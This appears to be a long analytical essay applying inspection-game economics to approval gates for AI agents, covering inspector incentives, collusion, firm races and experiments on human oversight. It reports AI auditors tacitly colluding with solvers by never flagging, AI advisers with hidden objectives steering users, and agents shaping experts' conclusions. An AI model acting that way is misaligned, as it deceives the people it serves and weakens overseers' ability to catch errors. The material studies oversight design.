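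### Inspectors who commit

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, objected that the paradox disappears if the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the organisation announces that software will pick 1.1% of requests at random and that the inspector must check all those picked. A bypass now has an expected penalty of $1.65 and gains the engineer only $1.50, so the engineer reviews everything. Checking costs 5.5 cents per request, compared with 5 cents in the equilibrium without commitment. The extra half cent eliminates a loss of 30 cents per request, since 10% of requests had been bypassed and each bypass lost the organisation $3 on average ($5 of preventable harm minus $2 of saved time). The size of the penalty also matters again, because at $300 the organisation could get full compliance by checking 0.55% of requests.

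The promise is hard to keep because, when everyone complies, every check wastes $5 and an inspector with any discretion would rather skip it. Tsebelis had considered police who choose their patrol rate first, and thought this changed nothing, because police who had stopped all speeding would then want to patrol less. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that the police stick to the announced rate even when they would prefer a lower one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an enforcer can bind itself. An organisation can do so fairly well if software selects the requests to check and the audit budget is protected, but not if a manager can cancel audits in a busy quarter.

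*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook survey, covers the standard topic of commitment, in which the inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and keeping to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period while the other side counts them. If the inspector commits to a strategy, the other side obeys as long as inspections remain. An engineer who knows that the team has had its four audits for the year therefore has less reason to comply. Making a new random choice about whether to inspect each request avoids this problem because the inspections never run out.

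Repeated play can partly replace a binding promise. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), a debate with Tsebelis, William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated, which gives the inspector a reputation to protect. Skipping the checks on 1,000 requests would save the organisation $55. If engineers then noticed and bypassed everything, it would lose those savings within 19 requests. But they might be slow to notice. At an inspection rate of 1.1%, about one in twenty runs of 270 requests contains no check, so an engineer handling 100 requests a day would need nearly three days without a check to become suspicious. The threat of bypassing also deters skipped checks only if whoever skips them bears some of the later loss.

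*Commitment versus Flexibility* includes games in which the offender moves first and the enforcer decides what to do after seeing the offence. An inspector who finds a gate switched off is certain to earn $45 by following it up. The engineer can predict this and leaves the gate on, even though the inspector has not promised to follow up. The paradox is therefore mostly a problem for hidden bypasses, especially rubber-stamping.

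Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also objected that, even if both sides choose at the same time, penalties are irrelevant only when the choices are all-or-nothing and the change in payoffs is small enough. In the table, a penalty of $1 would be less than the gain from a bypass, so the engineer would bypass even if the inspector checked every request. Raising the penalty to $2 would cut bypassing from 100% to 10%, but any further increase would not reduce it further. Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models, one with several possible offences and one in which neither side fully knows the other's payoffs, and got his original result from both.

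In Franckx's model, which explains much of the disagreement, individuals can choose among several levels of effort. The fines help determine which two levels a person alternates between, but the inspector's costs and rewards determine how often the person chooses each. At an approval gate, a much larger penalty for approving requests unread might lead reviewers to skim requests instead of rubber-stamping them, without making them cut corners any less often.

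### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues, a group at Princeton, built an inspection game out of two AI models. A solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for a fuller check. The solver gains Ω from giving a bad answer that looks good. It receives a reward r_A normally and a lower one, r_M, if an audit finds the answer bad. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for every audit, and loses r_fp if the answer turns out to be fine. The equilibrium is

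share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

share of answers audited = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

If false alarms carry no penalty, the share of bad answers is r_audit/r_catch, which is k/R again, and the audit rate is g/F. Penalizing false alarms raises the share of bad answers. If the inspector in the worked example lost another $10 after every check that found nothing, say from annoying a careful colleague, the bypass rate would rise from 10% to 25%. People may be less sensitive to this penalty than the formula implies. In an experiment reported in *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025), harsher reprimands for punishing the innocent reduced wrongful punishments but left crime unchanged.

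Because learning agents don't reliably settle at this equilibrium, the Princeton group kept changing the rewards during training. They used two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. In each round, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes, trained both models under it, and scored the results on held-out problems, penalising undetected wrong answers most heavily. It then favoured the schemes that had recently scored well.

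After 80 rounds, the share of responses that were wrong programs, which the group calls the hallucination rate, had fallen from 61.9% to 28.6%. That was 52% lower than in the best of the three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards and one that trained the solver alone, which all ended at about 60% or slightly higher. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.8%, which was 32% lower than the 84% under one of the fixed schemes. However, declining to answer doesn't count as a hallucination, and on LiveCodeBench the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained under that fixed scheme. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

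The experiment shows that adjusting rewards can help when two learners are adapting to each other. It doesn't test the paradox of penalties, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't double a penalty and measure the effect on the error rate. It also provides little evidence about how employees would respond. The paper uses "incentive" only to mean that training makes some outputs more probable than others. Employees hear about a new penalty in advance, discuss whether it is fair, and can resign. A firm could hardly try 80 rounds of pay schemes on them, and it usually has no set of tests that reveals which approvals were wrong. The equilibrium argument applies to employees better than the 52% figure does. When an AI system or an employee starts to look reliable, whoever monitors them has less reason to keep checking.

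The conflict disappears if both sides want the same thing. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets an AI agent choose between acting and asking while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. When the two share one set of rewards, covering both safety violations and the burden of asking, there is a pair of fixed strategies where neither side gains by changing its own. The agent can ask at risky steps and act alone elsewhere. In the paper, the designer has to arrange these shared rewards. In the worked example, an engineer who bore 40% of the harm would need no inspector.

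### Paying inspectors who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying inspectors for each catch can fail, even if inspectors respond to rewards. It models a proposed system in which governments license private regulators and every AI company has to hire one. A regulator can invest in good evaluation tools or do the job cheaply and detect nothing. The companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safely to work.

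Under what Bova and colleagues call bounty incentives, the government pays regulators only for the unsafe behaviour they catch. A good regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns nothing to cover the cost of its tools. Regulators therefore have little reason to invest in them, and companies have little reason to be careful. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays the regulator unless it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator should have detected, so a regulator that prevents every violation gets its full fee.

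The worked example gives the same result if engineers can see how often the inspector checks. Suppose the inspector sets the rate and keeps the $50 bounty. At 1.1%, everyone complies and the inspector loses 5.5 cents per request. At 0.9%, everyone bypasses, each check earns $45, and the inspector makes about 40 cents per request. The inspector therefore prefers the lower rate, so the gate stops working. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) also found that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more infractions. The advice to raise R is therefore safe only if the inspector can't choose the rate publicly in advance, or if somebody else chooses it.

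The inspector could instead receive a fee of $1 per request and forfeit it if a missed bypass is discovered. Checking 1.1% of requests costs the inspector 5.5 cents per request, leaving 94.5 cents. Checking nothing saves the 5.5 cents but risks the dollar, so the inspector prefers to deter bypasses as long as more than 5.5% of missed bypasses would be discovered. This result depends on engineers being able to see the inspection rate. If they couldn't, the threat of losing the fee would work just like a bounty of the same expected value. Someone also has to look for bypasses the inspector missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government with a strong monitoring capacity of its own.

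Paying regulators too much can also backfire, because generous fees can lead to close supervision of AI systems that pose little risk, which slows their developers needlessly. Better regulators help only where they change what companies do. Some companies would be safe anyway, and others would stay reckless because even a good regulator catches too few violations. These results come from simulations of 50 regulators and 50 companies with assumed costs and detection rates, so they support the direction of the effect but not any particular fee. A firm could pay its own auditors on similar terms.

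### Collusion between inspector and inspected

An inspector who finds a bypass can also keep quiet about it. In the worked example, reporting it earns the inspector $50 and costs the engineer $150. Any private payment between those amounts leaves both better off than a report would. Doubling the penalty to $300 widens the gap between the two amounts from $100 to $250, so a harsher penalty makes collusion more tempting. Inside a firm, the payment is more likely to be a favour, such as the engineer later overlooking approvals the inspector gave without reading.

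One solution, which Agarwal and colleagues trace to a 1974 paper by Becker and George Stigler, is to reward enforcers so well that collusion no longer pays. The reward for a report would have to match the engineer's penalty, $150. But an inspector who earns $150 per report might make up violations. Another solution is to punish collusion. If a second auditor uncovers one corrupt deal in five and the inspector then loses $500, the expected loss of $100 also closes the gap.

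Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, expect punishing the monitor to reduce corruption more than it reduces the original offence. The punishment affects the monitor directly, but it affects the offender only by making the monitor more likely to refuse a bribe and report the offence. The penalty for the offence stays the same.

An auditor, human or AI, can collude with a solver without any agreement, because never flagging anything saves effort and pleases everyone. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending every flagged answer to a judge, who could be a person, along with a random share of the unflagged ones. The draw takes place after the auditor has decided, and neither the solver nor the auditor can see it. Both can then be penalised for a missed error, but deterrence still requires a penalty that is large relative to the gain and a judge who can tell good answers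 from bad. Checking few unflagged answers also makes the organisation's estimate of how many errors are getting through noisy. If the judge sees 2% of the unflagged answers, each one checked represents fifty in that estimate.

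## Models of competition between firms and of harm that falls on others

Competition gives firms a reason to bypass approval gates even when reviewers are diligent and inspectors are effective. Managers who believe their gates prevent real losses may still remove the gates because a rival without them would take their customers.

### Two firms and a market worth 100

Suppose two firms sell the same AI service in a market worth 100 a year. If they work at equal speed, each earns 50. If only one firm skips its approval gates, it works faster and earns 70, leaving 30 for the other. Skipping also costs a firm an average of 10 a year in failures it has to pay for.

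| | Firm B keeps its gates | Firm B skips its gates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its gates | A: 50; B: 50 | A: 30; B: 60 |
| Firm A skips its gates | A: 60; B: 30 | A: 40; B: 40 |

Whatever B does, A earns 10 more by skipping, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and end with 40 each, although both would have had 50 if they had kept their gates. Even managers who value the gates would skip them, because skipping wins 20 in sales whatever the rival does. They would keep the gates only if they expected skipping to cost the firm more than 20, twice the 10 assumed here.

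A firm that would otherwise skip the gates will keep them if the expected penalty for skipping is above 10. At 11, a firm that skips earns 49 instead of 50 if its rival keeps the gates, and 29 instead of 30 if its rival skips. If both firms face the penalty, both keep their gates and earn 50, and neither pays a penalty. If only A faces it, A keeps its gates and earns 30, while B skips and earns 60. A firm might therefore oppose a penalty on itself alone but welcome a law that binds every firm. If the chance of detection is 1%, an expected penalty above 10 requires a fine above 1,000, or more than twenty years of a firm's normal earnings.

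So far the example counts only the losses that the firms pay for. Suppose each firm's failures cost customers and bystanders another 30 a year. When both firms skip their gates, they cause 80 of harm in a market worth 100, and they still split the sales equally. They skip because each pays for only 10 of the 40 in harm it causes and can take customers from the other. Either firm would keep its gates if it had to pay for all 40, or if it had no rival and still paid for only 10. The example assumes that speed only moves customers from one firm to the other. If faster work also made the service more valuable, some of the skipping could be efficient.

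### Races to be first

Economists and AI researchers have built larger versions of this game to study developers racing towards very powerful AI. The precaution in these models is safety work in a laboratory, but approval gates also reduce the risk of failure and slow down whoever uses them.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that each team draws its ability at random between 0 and μ and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

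Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e·n). Teams therefore choose less safety when they have more rivals, because a team that will probably lose expects little harm from cutting safety. When μ is large, ability matters more than shortcuts, so teams take more care.

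The paper also derives the risk when teams know more. With e at 1 and μ at 2, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to cut safety to win, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But adding teams or information can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own ability and the importance of ability (μ) is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, since only weak teams cut safety and five teams are rarely all weak. When enmity (e) and μ are both low, two teams are safer if they know everyone's ability than if they know only their own. With both at 0.5, the risk is 67% in the first case and 78%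 in the second.

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams copy whichever strategy has earned the most instead of calculating the best one. A careful team pays for precautions and advances one step per round. A reckless team advances σ steps, but with probability r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. If the race is short, the prize at the end matters far more than income along the way. Two reckless teams then finish σ times as fast as two careful ones and split the prize, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − r. Both teams are therefore better off being careful if r is above 1 − 1/σ, which is 33% when σ is 1.5.

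That is not enough for careful behaviour to spread, because a careful team wins nothing against a reckless team and half the prize against another careful one. A reckless team wins the whole prize against a careful team and half against another reckless one, which adds up to three times as much. Careful behaviour spreads only if r is above 1 − 1/(3σ), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams become reckless although all would do better by being careful, as in the two-firm game. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk and a rule requiring precautions would do harm. With more teams, the 78% threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless team that wins.

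In long races, income in each round matters more than the distant prize, and careful teams usually do better. Han and colleagues find that when setbacks are rare, teams can be too careful, and society would gain if they took more risks. Whether to regulate a race therefore depends on how long it will last and how likely setbacks are, and competitors may disagree about both.

People in a laboratory don't behave quite as this model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and raised that player's own risk of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose unsafe development about as often with a 90% cap as with a 60% cap, and their attitudes to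 risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. But in the fullest regression, which covered 338 participants, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80%. Falling behind also made unsafe choices more likely, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and no choice in the experiment harmed an outsider. Still, the results suggest that a firm might drop its gates after seeing a rival do so, even if its own risks had not changed.

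### When rivals hold back

Firms that compete year after year can punish each other for skipping gates. In the two-firm game, suppose each firm keeps its gates until it sees the other skip, and then skips forever. A firm that skips first gains 10 a year until its rival notices, and loses 10 a year afterwards. If its managers value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, skipping doesn't pay even if the rival takes six years to notice. If they value it at only 70%, perhaps because the market may not last, skipping pays if the rival takes two years or more to notice.

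Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse this kind of restraint between two profit-maximising AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at 40% of their top speed. Racing then adds six percentage points of growth compared with keeping pace with safety research, so if the annual risk of disaster is constant, both firms are better off slowing down once it exceeds about 6%. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low enough, and is not an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. In between, either outcome can persist, so it matters what each firm expects the other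 to do.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information increases danger because teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information to decide when to gamble but not to punish a rival. Mutual restraint is hard to sustain for approval gates because a competitor may notice that a firm ships faster, but can rarely tell whether anyone there reads the requests they approve.

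*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of shared risk, in which a catastrophe that would hit every competitor does not affect a firm's decision to move first, because the firm faces it whether it wins or loses. That reasoning is sound if the disaster is just as likely when the rival moves first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses can lower the risk for both firms. Most harm at an approval gate is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, since a firm that reviews its own agents' actions prevents failures that its rival would not have caused anyway.

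*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three AI laboratories to separate the effects of competition from those of harm that falls on others. When the laboratories race, they pass through a critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the two forces can be removed. Its share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because the others slow only part of the way.

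These percentages describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose the assumed speed. The model is more useful for showing why making firms pay for harm may not be enough when the prize for being first is large.

The size of the prize also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which identifies a market size above which firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them. The two-firm game has a milder version of this effect. In a market worth 40, a firm that skipped its gates would gain only 8 in sales, less than the 10 it would lose, so both firms would keep them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety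 towards speed, which supports the older result about the number of rivals.

But competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. Under other conditions, firms hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, and too few enter the market. A firm might likewise keep its approval gates for another year to see what happens to a competitor that removed them.

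### When checking costs more than doing the work

The two-firm game takes the advantage of skipping as given. Catalini and colleagues argue that this advantage will grow. For every task, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of doing the work falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verification depends on the reviewer's wage and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show up, so extra computing power doesn't directly reduce it.

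A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, but it checks the result only when checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay. Suppose a worker would charge $100 for a task, an expert would charge $40 to check an AI's version, and the firm would pay at most $25 for the check. If the AI costs $120, the worker does the task. If the AI's cost falls to $5, the firm automates the task and leaves the result unchecked, even though the price of checking and the harm from a mistake are the same as before. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for cases where a firm can afford to automate a task but not to verify the result.

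In their model, the unverified and misdirected output equals (1 − τ)·(1 − v)·L, where L is the volume of AI work, v is the share that people can verify, and τ is the degree to which the AI does what its users intended. (The letter v replaces the paper's own symbol.) Suppose reviewers check 8,000 of 10,000 actions, and 5% of actions are off target. About 100 bad actions go unchecked. If the volume rises tenfold to 100,000 while the reviewers still check 8,000 and the off-target rate stays at 5%, about 4,600 bad actions go unchecked, 46 times as many.

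Customers and others bear much of the damage, so a firm bases its checking budget on the liability it expects, and spends the minimum if it expects none. Catalini and colleagues also treat verification as a public good, because one firm's tools and lessons help others. In their model, each firm adds effort until the cost of another unit equals the firm's own share of the benefit. If that cost rises in proportion to effort and each unit is equally useful, a firm that bears 10% of the harm makes a tenth of the effort that would be best for society.

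They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because people learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work, which firms automate first. In the simplest version of the model, halving routine work eventually halves the stock of experience and doubles the cost of checking, unless training in simulations replaces the lost practice.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that checking stays expensive. Catalini and colleagues note that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. Software can also do the checking, as the classifier in Claude Code does. They answer that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so more work seems to be verified while errors still get through. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how often the errors overlap or measure how fast the two costs are changing in real firms.

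### Teams that share reviewers

The same logic applies inside a firm when several teams send requests to the same reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a day and four teams send 50 requests each. Every request gets 90 seconds, which is enough for the reviewer to catch everything. With less time, the catch rate falls in proportion. As in the earlier example, the average harm is $5 per request before review. Each team could have its agents do more work and send 100 requests a day, and the extra work would be worth $150 to that team.

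If one team doubles its requests, the reviewer has 72 seconds per request and misses 20% of the harm. That team loses $100 to its own missed errors but still comes out $50 ahead. The other three lose $50 each, so the firm is $100 worse off. Each of the other teams has the same choice, and sending more requests earns it more than holding back, whatever the rest do. When all four double their requests, the reviewer has 45 seconds per request and misses half the harm. Each team gains $150 of work and loses $250 to missed errors, leaving it $100 a day worse off than when all four held back.

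In this example, each team pays in full for the harm its own requests cause, but not for the reviewer's attention it takes from other teams. The reviewer's time is another commons, like those of LaPosta and Herley, and teams can exhaust it while following every rule. The reviewer then has little choice but to skim requests or rubber-stamp them. If requests wait in a queue instead, a team with a deadline has a reason to route its work around the gate.

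Catalini and colleagues expect reviewers to respond to such overload by checking only a sample. They also expect scarce experts to go where failure is most expensive for the firm deploying the AI, such as healthcare and finance. Within a firm, that would leave the least review for teams whose mistakes mainly harm outsiders.

### Customers, reputation and the value of verification

Markets also give firms reasons to keep their gates, because some customers will pay for reliability. In the two-firm game, a firm gains from being the only one to skip its gate only if it takes more than 60 of the market. If enough customers preferred the careful firm to reduce that share from 70 to 59, both firms would keep their gates without any penalty. That would cut the advantage of skipping by a little over half, and it could happen even if customers still cared more about speed than about reliability.

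Customers can favor careful firms only if they know which firms are careful. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with a trustworthy record of how it was produced and who approved it. They expect a "lemons market", in which cheap unverified work drives out verified work, where buyers can't tell the two apart. The record would be worthless to buyers if approvers rubber-stamped the work.

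Reputation penalizes a firm through business lost after a failure, rather than before the sale. If each year of skipping review has a one in twenty chance of causing a public failure, the lost business must be worth more than 200 to offset the yearly gain of 10. That is four years of normal earnings for either firm. An established firm might stand to lose that much, but a start-up that expects to win the market or close within two years does not. Reputation is also a weak deterrent when a failure takes years to appear or when nobody can trace it to a skipped review.

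The race model of Han and colleagues includes a simple form of reputation. A reckless team may be found out, and then nobody uses its product and it earns nothing that round. In long races, a high chance of exposure makes teams careful. If exposed teams also lose their income in later rounds, the effect is the same as perfect monitoring. In short races even this longer punishment changes nothing, partly because the model still lets an exposed team win the final prize. If customers or governments refused to deal with such a team, reputation would matter in short races too.

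Finally, Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm that is good at verification can safely automate more work than its rivals and guarantee the results. Its records of past mistakes, rejected drafts and near misses make later checks cheaper, and competitors can't easily copy them. They give the example of ElevenLabs, which launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026 after the agent passed a certification that included simulated attacks. They expect this advantage to last longest in regulated industries, where a firm must show that its checks work before it can deploy. In lightly regulated markets, they expect many firms to compete on speed until lawsuits or a damaged reputation force them to add checks.

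This advantage is hard to reconcile with the claim that verification is a public good. A firm that keeps its error records secret has more reason to invest in them, but other firms then have to learn from their own failures. If the firm shares its records, everyone's checks improve and its lead shrinks. Competition can therefore lead a few firms to build excellent gates without making gates common across the industry.

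## Experiments on approval, penalties and blame

The models so far assume a catch rate and a response to penalties. Experiments can measure both.

### One dangerous command

The catch rate of 13.6% in the worked example comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

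The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. With a sample of this size, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
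| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People mostly caught commands that the software also caught. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it let through. Having a person review whatever the check passed would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If unreviewed requests cause $5 of harm on average, as in the earlier example, that improvement is worth about three cents per request, which is less than the seven cents' worth of time it takes to click "approve". A reviewer who saw only a few requests a day might do better, but the study didn't test this.

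Human blocking also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At $5 of harm per request, the gate prevents 85 cents of harm at the start and 25 cents later. The compliance budget of Beautement and colleagues would predict this decline, but it could also reflect differences between testers, since each met only one dangerous command. People who click through prompts quickly get past 50 sooner, so the testers who met the command late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap.

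It doesn't report false alarms in the experiment either. Catch rates alone can't show whether the testers or the check did better overall, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but stop all work. The testers may have approved nearly every safe command, while the check may have blocked some of them.

The largest limitation is that the testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own code. In the model, their borne share was zero and they faced no known penalty, so a purely self-interested tester would have read nothing. Some did read, which suggests habit or professional pride. People guarding their own database have more reason to read, but the study provides little evidence of how much better they would do. The study is more informative about employees who expect no consequences from a bad approval. But the testers knew they were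 being watched, which might have made them more careful than they would be at work.

### Following an agent's lead

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation Apollo Research warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI developers are delegating more and more of their research decisions to AI agents. They argue that formal approval by a person may not amount to a decision by that person. As evidence of rubber-stamping, they cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

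In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic released in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Claude Code did the analysis alongside them. Each specialist made four choices about method and then recommended either expanding or ending the programme. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices, which included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms.

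Both options were defensible every time. A coin flip, which the participants did not know about, decided which one the agent would favour. The German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the agent had instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four choices of method, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

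This is strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't imply a 14% catch rate, because there was no wrong answer to catch. If either option would do, H is close to zero, and under the model there is no reason to spend effort resisting a well-argued suggestion. Relying on the agent may have been sensible. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious errors of method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the two groups were comparable, the specialists were deferring to an assistant that improved their work. Pistillo and colleagues don't mention that both options were defensible, which makes the result look more like negligence than it was.

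The final recommendation is the step in the trial that most resembles an approval gate. The agent's preference moved people by only 17 points at that step, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), though 50 people are too few to rule out a large effect. However, the agent's assigned preferences on the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. If the finding holds up, a gate at the end of a task has a weakness that more careful reading won't fix, because the agent has already shaped the conclusion the reviewer is judging.

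Another experiment, published by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in September 2026, is summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The 233 participants rated financial or emotional choices before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds of participants preferring it roughly five to eight times. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial choices and 20 in the emotional ones. More than three quarters of the participants still called these advisers helpful. In this experiment people did fail to notice bad advice, but they were choosing products or ways of coping with criticism, and nobody had asked them to supervise the adviser.

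None of these participants was a professional overseer. Pistillo and colleagues note that nobody has published a test of the human reviewers who work behind the automated monitors at AI companies. They propose planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers override, much as US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. This would directly measure d for the people with the authority to approve. The result would probably make the reviewers look better than they are, since people who suspect a test behave differently.

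### Punishment in the laboratory

Laboratory inspection games can show how reviewers respond to a penalty, which the approval experiments can't do because they included no penalties. The games also test the paradox of penalties, the prediction that a larger penalty reduces inspections but not violations.

People depart from equilibrium predictions even in very simple games of the same kind. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had pairs of players choose one of two options at the same time. The first player won if the choices matched, and the second won if they didn't. With equal prizes, players in both roles chose each option about half the time, as the theory predicts. The experimenters then raised one of the first player's prizes from 80 cents to $3.20. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose each option half the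 time, because the second player's prizes haven't changed. But 96% of first players chose the option with the larger prize. When the same prize was 44 cents, only 8% chose that option. The second players came much closer to their predicted rates, apparently because they guessed what the first players would do.

Heiko Rauhut tested the penalty version in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). Some participants could steal money from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. Under harsher punishment, inspectors inspected less, as the theory predicts, but participants also stole less, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. In the 2015 study mentioned earlier, Rauhut varied the inspectors' rewards instead. Higher rewards reduced stealing, as predicted, but also increased inspection.

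One explanation is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when more money is at stake. Economists call the resulting prediction a quantal response equilibrium. Suppose that in the earlier inspection game, every extra dollar of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7. With a penalty of $150, the engineer then bypasses 3.2% of requests and the inspector checks 3.3%. Doubling the penalty to $300 lowers these rates to 2.0% and 1.8%. Both rates fall, as they did in Rauhut's experiment. If neither player made mistakes, the bypass rate would stay at 10%. Only the direction of the changes matters here, because the 2.7 is an assumption.

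For an organisation, this makes penalties more useful than Tsebelis's argument implies, although the inspector still relaxes somewhat.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared punishing bad work with rewarding good work. A worker chose whether to make an effort while an employer chose whether to pay for an inspection. In some treatments, a worker caught shirking paid the employer a fine. In others, the employer paid the worker a bonus if an inspection showed that the worker had made an effort.

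In theory, these have very different effects, because the money also changes the inspector's incentives. Suppose the inspector in the gate example kept the engineer's $150 penalty on top of the usual $50 reward. Each catch would be worth $200, and the equilibrium bypass rate would fall from 10% to 5/200, or 2.5%. Now suppose the inspector instead had to pay a $10 bonus to every engineer found complying. Like the $10 loss for false alarms considered earlier, the bonus would raise the bypass rate from 10% to 25%.

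In the laboratory, fines did reduce shirking more than bonuses, but bonuses didn't increase it. Workers seem to have responded to the prospect of a reward without fully working out that employers would then inspect less. Nosenzo and colleagues found that models with this kind of imperfect response fitted the behaviour better than the exact equilibrium.

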